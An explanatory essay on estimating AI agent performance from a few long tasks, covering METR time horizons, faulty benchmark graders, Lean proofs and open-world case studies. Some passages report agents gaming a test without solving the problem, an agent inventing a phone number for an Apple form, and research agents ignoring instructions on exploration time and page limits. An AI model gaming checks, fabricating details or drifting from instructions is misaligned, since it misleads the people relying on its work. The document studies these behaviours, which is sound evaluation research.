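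An evaluator could instead have the agent write hundreds more reports for the AI to grade. With ρ² at 0.4, the five expert grades would in theory be as informative as about eight, but five are too few to measure the AI grader's bias. If the expert and the AI agreed on all five, the estimated bias and its margin of error would both be zero, even though, at 95% confidence, they could still disagree on up to 45% of reports. Even with enough human grades, the method only estimates what the experts would have said, so the evaluator would still need to correct for the experts' own mistakes.

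### Outputs that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can grade outputs by applying the same rule every time, but the rule or its implementation can be wrong. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) examined such a fault in a set-up built around τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests by changing a database. The benchmark's scoring function finds the correct final state by carrying out the reference solution in the agent's own database, and it leaves the resulting changes in place. Chen's software scored each run again after it had ended, so it often compared the reference solution's result with itself.

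Correcting the faulty check lowered the success rate over 4,320 runs from 94.3% to 65.5%. The check had passed at least 91% of the runs in which the agent left the database in the wrong state. Individual agents' success rates fell by between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. With so many runs, the wrong figure would have had a very small margin of error.

Formal proofs can come much closer to certainty. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice this takes a computer, and Lean is a widely used program for it. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains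 the result through two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant adds and subtracts certain products of the entries, while the permanent adds them all. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify the proofs to a much higher standard than a journal article requires. Readers no longer have to trust that a reviewer followed every step.

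Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from it, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries.

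A Lean proof may also follow a different argument from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the computer hasn't checked the written argument, which matters to someone grading the written explanation.

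When a check passes every correct output and no incorrect ones, the pass rate equals the success rate and needs no correction, but having few outputs still leaves uncertainty. One success in one attempt gives a 95% interval for the success rate from 0.025 to 1. That interval assumes the problem was chosen at random, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose which results to announce. Both companies' systems proved VP ≠ VNP, which makes it less likely that the success was a fluke of one system, but this is still evidence about a single problem.

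Experts who agree that the proof is correct can still disagree about what AI will prove next. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow writes that the more famous P versus NP question "remains far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson thinks a proof might come within a year, or even the next day, but says nobody knows. A record of every problem the systems attempted, including the failures, would be better evidence of what AI will prove next than another check of the proof, but the 722 papers don't provide one.

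## Using larger sets of tasks to predict performance on a few long ones

Evidence about long tasks can also come from shorter ones. An evaluator who can collect only five research reports can usually collect hundreds of runs on tasks that take a person minutes or hours and that a program can grade. Statisticians call it *borrowing strength* when they use plentiful results of one kind to improve an estimate about another. How much this helps depends on how closely the two kinds are related.

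### Hierarchical models and item response theory

A *hierarchical model* gives each kind of task its own success rate and treats these rates as draws from one distribution. An evaluator can estimate that distribution, including how widely the rates vary, from results on many kinds of task, and then use it as the prior instead of choosing one by judgement.

For example, an agent's success rates on dozens of other kinds of task might average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The distribution Beta(3, 2) has this average and spread. Five accepted reports turn it into Beta(8, 2), which gives a sixth report an 80% chance of acceptance. The same five reports would change the estimate less if the agent's rates varied less. With a standard deviation of 7 points, the matching distribution would be roughly Beta(30, 20), and the sixth report's chance would be 35/55, or 64%.

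This calculation assumes that research reports are a kind of task from the same pool as the others. If the evaluator added them because they are unusually hard, the starting estimate from the pool is too optimistic.

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for examinations, gives every task a difficulty and every system an ability. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

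where p is the chance that the system succeeds. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, from a table of which systems passed which tasks. Other systems' results on the long tasks help to estimate how hard those tasks are, and the agent's results on short tasks help to estimate its ability. The model can then predict how the agent would do on long tasks that it has never attempted.

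But if no system has ever passed a long task, the results put no upper limit on its difficulty, so the evaluator needs another way to measure it.

### METR's time horizon

METR uses human working time as that measure. To estimate the time horizon that Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

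where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the length at which p is 50%) and b is the slope. Each time t doubles, the log odds of success fall by b. This is the Rasch model with a slope added and with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

METR's January 2026 suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR calculates the confidence intervals by bootstrapping over task families, individual tasks and attempts.

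The data are thinnest for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the other 26. Still, adding tasks to the previous suite, which had only 14 of that length, helped. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

Newer models soon reached the limit of what this suite could measure, too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

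| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

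A horizon is also an average over tasks that may vary widely in difficulty for the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours in METR's earlier results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve can therefore accurately predict the average success rate on tasks of a given length but poorly predict whether the model will succeed on any one of them.

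### How the slope affects predictions

Two models with the same horizon can have different chances of success on longer tasks if their slopes differ. If the horizon is four hours, a 16-hour task is two doublings beyond it. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the log odds of success are −1.2, so the predicted chance is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 23%. With a slope of 1, the log odds are −2, and the chance is 12%.

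| Human time for the task | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 12% |
| 40 hours | 12% | 3% |
| 160 hours | 4% | 0.5% |

The two predictions differ by a factor of two at 16 hours and by a factor of eight at 160 hours. Few tasks are longer than the best models' horizons, so the slopes for these models come mostly from shorter tasks.

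Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. In its note on modelling choices, METR changed the record of Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks. A steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the curve fitted to the real record was shallow. A shallow curve also predicts more successes on very long tasks, where there were no results to contradict it.

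METR normally fits a separate slope for each model. The horizons it published for Opus 4.6 at 50% and 80% success imply a slope of about 0.4. When METR made all models share one slope, the same results implied a slope of about 0.6 and a horizon of a little over eight hours. For a task that takes about a month (167 working hours), the curve with the separate slope predicts a success rate of roughly 17%, and the curve with the shared slope predicts roughly 8%. The shared slope better predicted results on families of tasks that METR had left out of the fit, but none of those tasks was close to a month long.

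### Disputes about the estimates

METR thinks the choice of tasks affects its results more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the model did so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. A handful of long tasks can therefore largely determine the result, even in a suite of 228.

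Estimates of human time are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

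An outside analysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found a bias in the opposite direction. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, many of whom would have needed longer than those who succeeded. Including failed attempts in the calculation raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

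*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions whether a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. The paper reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI models, using an item response model that estimates each task's difficulty separately and doesn't assume a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily across shorter and longer ones. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

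To check their model, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their model was more accurate than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it matters less for current systems. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could become unusually flat or steep again beyond the longest tasks now in the suite, and nobody could detect this from the shorter tasks.

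In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no available scale makes one unit of AI capability mean the same amount of improvement everywhere. This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving, but it matters less for predicting success on a long task, which requires only that the curve give the right probability at that length.

METR mostly defends the trend across models. In a note METR published, one of the original paper's main authors says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He still stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six or seven months, because the tasks range about 10,000-fold in length and moderate errors in individual times hardly affect the trend.

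The trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old suite and 131 days with the January one. But even a perfectly known trend would not help much in predicting whether a particular agent can write a good research report, because the evaluator also needs the agent's own horizon and slope, which are much less certain.

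### How METR measures the newest models

By June 2026, METR could no longer find the limits of the strongest models with its existing tasks. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used only 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound on the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find a bound.

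METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model sometimes misreading subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, making poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR also considered trends from earlier models and some information from Anthropic. Combining evidence in this way is another form of borrowing strength, but it relies on expert judgement instead of a fitted curve.

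METR's November update found a similar weakness in judgement. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. But their capabilities on tasks that a program can check continued to grow exponentially. This matters for the five research reports because a model's results on checkable tasks may overstate its ability to choose a good question or recognise a weak argument.

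METR is also trying a method that doesn't require a large set of tasks. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the result covers only one task.

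### Choosing a few tasks to represent many

If an evaluator can run only a small part of a benchmark, choosing the tasks carefully might make the result more accurate. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating More with Less*, using ten agent benchmarks, each with published results for 12 to 101 agents. They compared 14 ways of choosing tasks, including random selection, none of which used any agent's results. For each method, they measured the gap between an agent's success rate on the chosen tasks and on the whole benchmark.

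CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of published research, is the closest case to a handful of outputs. Estimating an agent's success rate from nine randomly chosen tasks out of 45 gave a median error of 9.3 percentage points, which is large given that the typical agent succeeds on only about 23% of the tasks. Category partition, which sorts tasks into groups by features such as subject and length and takes one from each group in turn, reduced the error to 4.4 points. On SWE-bench Verified, using 100 of the 500 tasks gave an error of 3.3 points with random selection and 1.8 with category partition.

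Category partition had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on USACO, a set of programming contest problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. An evaluator with a new benchmark would not know in advance which result to expect. Random selection is a safer default because it has no systematic bias on any benchmark.

Choosing tasks because they look hard is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can give a poor estimate of overall performance. Asgari and colleagues selected the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an AI model rated hardest. The typical agent failed 53 of them, compared with 27 in a random selection, and the success rate on the hard tasks differed from the rate on the full benchmark by 26 points. These comparisons used the plain success rate, whereas an item response model could correct for the difficulty of the selected tasks.

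Even the best selection method in this study predicts only the score on a known benchmark. Without a list of all research questions to choose from, an evaluator can't expect the same accuracy from five reports.

### Whether training gains carry over

Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this doesn't prove that the benchmarks require the same abilities. A developer with more money might train its model separately for each benchmark. Training a model to improve on one set of tasks and measuring how its performance changes on the rest provides more direct evidence.

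Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B on 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, web browsing and other office work. A successful run typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. They first trained the model to imitate 3,000 high-scoring runs by another model, then trained it on the tasks with rewards for meeting their requirements. They kept the tasks and graders of five outside benchmarks out of the training.

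| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 new tasks from the training collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (using many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

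The two software results are the most interesting because the training collection contained no software engineering. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of runs in which the model tested its work with standard software rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. This suggests that the model learned a general habit of checking its work, which helped on unfamiliar tasks.

Every gain outside the training collection was smaller than the gain within it. The largest was on Toolathlon, which had inspired the training tasks and shared some of their tools. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, so its gain of 2.8 points is only two or three tasks. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, and if they are treated as independent, the 95% interval for its gain is about 1.5 to 10 points. That interval does not include variation between training runs, and Mehta and colleagues did only one full run.

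Some of the improvement may also come from the model trying harder, because the training gave small rewards for using tools and finishing normally even when the work was poor. The experiment is good evidence that different kinds of agent task require some of the same abilities. But the training tasks were already long, so it doesn't test whether success on five-minute tasks predicts success on week-long ones.

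### Do long tasks need the same abilities as short ones?

All these methods assume that the long tasks draw on the same abilities as the tasks that supply most of the data. For METR's software tasks, this assumption holds fairly well within the range of lengths tested. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans strongly predicts its difficulty for AI, and their model could predict results on families of tasks that were not used to fit it.

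Human time is a much poorer guide elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that it predicted AI success only weakly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's note reports that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It also reports that OpenAI found no relationship between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success at them, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. The note describes this result as still unexplained.

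Long projects may also require abilities that short tasks never test. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most human projects that last months involve working with other people. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A research report also depends on deciding what is worth investigating, which matters much less in an engineering task with a fixed goal.

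*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in late 2026 on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, though two had the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks. This result doesn't contradict the index, which ranks models and doesn't predict how often they will meet an employer's standard. But it shows that a user can't infer from a top ranking that a model is ready for such work.

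An evaluator can account for these doubts by adding a term to the model for how far performance on long tasks may depart from the curve. If the model allows for a large departure, its predictions depend more on the few direct results than they otherwise would, and less on the short tasks. Results from the short tasks alone can't show how large a departure to allow for.

Results on just five long tasks can sometimes expose a bad prediction. If the curve gives an agent a 23% chance on each 16-hour task, the agent would pass all five only about once in 1,500 attempts. If the grading was sound and nobody picked the tasks to suit the agent, five passes would be strong evidence that the curve is too pessimistic. Five failures would be much less informative, because an agent with a 23% chance on each task would still fail all five 27% of the time. An evaluator would need about 80 tasks of this length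 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 23% from one of 12%, and METR's January suite has five.

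## Case studies of single long runs

Some tasks are so long and expensive that nobody attempts them even five times. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents can build a compiler or publish an app may have only one run. Kapoor and colleagues argue that such runs are still worth doing and documenting. They use the term *open-world evaluations* for studies of one or a few long, messy, real-world tasks, in which people judge performance mainly by examining closely what the agent did.

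### The case for open-world evaluations

Benchmarks can make agents look better or worse than they are. Each task must be specified precisely enough for a program to grade it, and a developer can then train a model on tasks of exactly that form. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a platform for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A high score may therefore reflect practice on similar tasks. An agent may also score low only because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Clearing such obstacles by hand across hundreds of tasks would take too long, but in a single long run a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue.

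The argument also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Estimating an agent's average performance takes many tasks, but one task may be enough to find out the most an agent can do with a large budget and help with incidental obstacles, because a single success can show that a capability exists.

Kapoor and colleagues offer five criteria for an open-world evaluation. It takes place in a real setting with live users or services, uses tasks that would take a person days or weeks, includes only a few of them, allows people to step in when the agent meets an incidental obstacle, and draws its findings mainly from the agent's logs instead of an average score. A study can qualify without meeting all five. Anthropic's compiler experiment qualifies even though it ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, because it was one long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment.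 OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of long professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work and an ordinary benchmark when a language model does.

The main practical use that Kapoor and colleagues propose is early warning. Tasks that agents can now do only with help and at great expense may soon be cheap and routine, and governments and companies need time to prepare.

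They also concede many weaknesses. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, and the internet keeps changing, so an agent may succeed next year because somebody has posted a solution. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and readers will miss things. Human help also makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved. In one of the ten studies they survey, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents found ways to pass the test without solving the problem when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

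Luck in a single run can also outweigh the difference between two agents. The essay version of the paper says that case studies of single runs are "not useful for comparing the accuracy of different models or agents".

Almost every earlier study in the survey also lacked something basic, such as a record of human help, public logs or a clear statement of the ability being tested. The lack of such a statement caused much of the argument over two large software projects in early 2026.

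### A compiler and a browser

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can carry out. The project took two weeks and cost about $20,000, and a person monitored the agents. The finished program could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, as well as the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the "torture tests" for GCC, the standard free compiler.

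Critics soon found serious faults in the compiler. It produced less efficient programs than GCC with all optimisations turned off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines of code, fixing one bug tended to break something that had worked. The first complaint on the project's public page was that the compiler could not compile "hello world", a beginner's first program, without extra set-up.

Kapoor and colleagues report that readers disagreed about the result. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics compared the compiler with what a competent compiler engineer would have produced. The experiment showed that agents could work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task and write a compiler that handles large, real programs. Some readers inferred that agents could now write software fit for other people to use and maintain. Efficiency and ease of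 repair matter as much as passing tests for that claim, and the evidence on both was unfavourable. The 99% pass rate describes only this compiler, and agents might do worse on a large program without such thorough tests to guide them.

A month earlier, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had coordinated hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents to build a web browser. They worked for a week without interruption and wrote more than a million lines of code, including a new engine that turns a web page's code into an image on the screen. Kapoor and colleagues report that the run used about three billion tokens and cost between $10,000 and $50,000. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary users. One person who tried to build it from the published code reported 32 errors and no stable version to fall back on. Others found that the welcome page froze.

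Lin's experiment showed that a large group of agents can keep working on one program for a week and produce something that partly works. The outcome depended heavily on how the agents were organised. When they all had equal standing, only two or three did effective work, and the project recovered after a change to a hierarchy. The result is therefore evidence about GPT-5.2 agents working in a hierarchy. Whether it shows that agents can "build a browser" depends on what counts as a browser. The million lines of code don't help settle this, because they measure how much the agents wrote, and a good engineer might have needed fewer.

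Both accounts came from companies that sell AI coding tools and had a reason to publicise projects that went well. The companies also published the code, which let outsiders find the faults. Kapoor and colleagues don't blame the experimenters for the confusion, since they were among the first to try such studies, but think it would have helped to say from the start that the aim was to test how long agents can work productively, not whether they can produce finished software.

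### An app in Apple's App Store

For their own first study, Kapoor and colleagues chose the target beforehand. Many benchmarks already test whether agents can write code, so the researchers asked for a simple iPhone app and focused on the other work needed to publish it, such as obtaining digital certificates, posting a privacy policy, completing Apple's questionnaires and passing a review by Apple's staff. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold for long-running tasks. It had a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50, and two dry runs exposed faults in the scaffold before the real attempt.

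The agent needed about 45 minutes and $25 to write a breathing-exercise app, post the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. Nearly all of the $1,000 total went on checking whether Apple had reached a decision, partly because the researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, without prompting, the agent began handing the checks to subagents (separate copies it starts for particular jobs) and keeping shorter notes, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

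People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's rules, their own requirement to approve the release, and a crash in OpenClaw. They acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had already received the login details it could not find.

The agent made another error that nobody noticed until later. It had asked for help with the login details, but it invented a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. The researchers had told it that they would count unnecessary requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

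The study showed that an agent could take a simple app from an instruction to the App Store with very little help. It was weaker evidence that the app was good, because a switch for turning on sound did nothing and the picture advertising the app had obvious formatting errors, yet Apple approved both. Apple's reviewers also raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to respond to a rejection, where it might well have failed.

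Kapoor and colleagues inferred that app stores might soon face large numbers of automated submissions, and they warned Apple four weeks before publishing. This inference does not require a high success rate. One approval in one attempt is compatible with an approval rate as low as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate and $25 per submission, a spammer would spend about $1,000 per published app, not counting monitoring and replacing banned accounts. A business with one important app to publish would need much better evidence that the agent usually succeeds.

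### Shadow evaluations of AI research

Publishing an app has a definite end point, whereas a researcher often has to decide what would count as an answer. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, a group that overlaps heavily with the app study's, published a method for testing agents on this kind of work. An agent is given the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the paper then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*, because the agent follows the path of the original study without seeing it.

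The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, known as Personas, is whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second concerns TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The task is to build an alarm that goes off when new data have made such a model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The method must also use something particular to these models.

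Each main run used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 in model credits, additional computing credits and full web access. The agents had five days, and Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth after both agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject". The researchers also patched a fault in OpenClaw and asked for more readable versions of the papers, but they gave no hints about how to answer either question.

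| Criterion | Highest possible score | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall | 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Reviewers identified specific faults in the agent's reasoning. On the Personas paper, David Africa of UK AISI objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand and that its main measure might be circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. On the TabPFN paper, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto wrote that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and made a "huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal could.

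Both reviewers also praised parts of the work. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing computers and used hundreds of hours of GPU time on real experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. The Personas agent produced a result that Africa thought significant. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

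### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to work out how agents with good first ideas ended up with poor papers. The first failure was poor judgement about what good research requires. The agents tested their ideas on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and treated the negative results as real findings. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having seen some positive results from the first method.

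The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a stronger experiment. When one outside AI tool was more generous than the rest, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

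A third problem was that neither agent abandoned a failing project and started again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it committed to arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. The study's design may have contributed, since the agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure.

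They also managed their resources badly. Both used less than half of their model credits, although they could check the balance at any time and had been told to spend what was left. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.

The agents gradually stopped following instructions. They acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them. Only one agent used the paid review that each had received. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit onto a tenth page, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

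These failures appeared in all five runs of the study. Before the two main runs, Kirgis and colleagues ran a pilot on each question with the model's extended reasoning turned off. The resulting papers were so poor that the team did not send them to the experts. After the main runs, they repeated the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

The repeat run again produced underpowered experiments and no new contribution. This time, however, the agent found and used a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. It also spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Kirgis and colleagues count this as the same failure to manage resources, but "poor resource awareness" is a broad category if it includes both spending too little and spending too fast, since the two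 would need different remedies.

### What the coauthors expected

Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators, asking them to predict what would happen. The collaborators knew how the scaffold worked, but the survey did not state the research questions.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Median 30% chance of a weak accept or better | Reviewers rejected both papers |
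| Median 60% chance of a novel or impressive answer, even without an acceptable paper | Some minor findings of interest, but no substantial answer |
| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | Both agents ran experiments too small to settle their questions |
| 6 of 12 expected the agent's own reviewer to be more lenient than the experts | It mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected more firmly |
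| 9 of 11 expected a loop of errors that the agent could not resolve | The agents overcame every technical obstacle except one fault in OpenClaw |
| 7 of 11 expected selective reporting | The logs showed no hiding or misrepresenting of results |

The forecasters correctly expected poor judgement but were too pessimistic about engineering. Seven of the twelve had named creativity and judgement as the likely cause of failure, and only one had named execution.

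The two rejections are only weak evidence about whose forecast was best. A forecaster who gave each paper a 30% chance of acceptance should have expected two rejections about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), and one who gave each a 10% chance should have expected them 81% of the time. The result is strong evidence only against the one respondent who put the chance of success at 95%, which implies a one-in-400 chance of two independent failures.

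Two of the other outcomes are debatable. The 60% forecast was about an answer that was novel and defensible or that impressed the reviewer, and it is unclear whether a few interesting side results qualify. Africa also wrote in his review that the results seemed to come from "post hoc choices", which is close to what many researchers mean by selective reporting, even if the agent concealed nothing. Africa and his colleague Konstantinos Voudouris were also among the forecasters, so they helped to decide whether their own predictions came true.

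### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues agree that two papers are a very small sample, but reply that the same failures appeared in all five runs. That consistency makes it less likely that the main runs were just unlucky. It is weaker evidence about other questions, because the five runs covered only two questions and four of the runs used the same model. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions they considered typical of empirical work at a leading conference, and they accept that agents might do better on incremental research. In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they call the findings tentative.

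The reviewers were coauthors of the study and were not blind. Kirgis and colleagues replied that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they published the reviews so that others could judge. At the time of publication, however, outsiders could read only one of the two papers, because the other shadowed a study that was still confidential. The AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms, which provides some independent support. But the agent's own reviewer rejected every draft it was given, and without a good paper for comparison, nobody can tell whether it can distinguish good papers from bad ones or rejects everything.

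Faults in the scaffold could also have held the agents back. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each reset erased some of the agent's memory. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the TabPFN run did not fail in a noticeably different way despite having far more resets, and that the repeat run in Codex had similar problems. This makes the bug an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how much the model itself contributed to the failures. A reader commenting on the companion essay argues that budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough depend largely on the scaffold. The Codex run was only a partial check, because the researchers spent less time refining that set-up. Eight of the twelve forecasters had said that a better scaffold might have prevented a failure.

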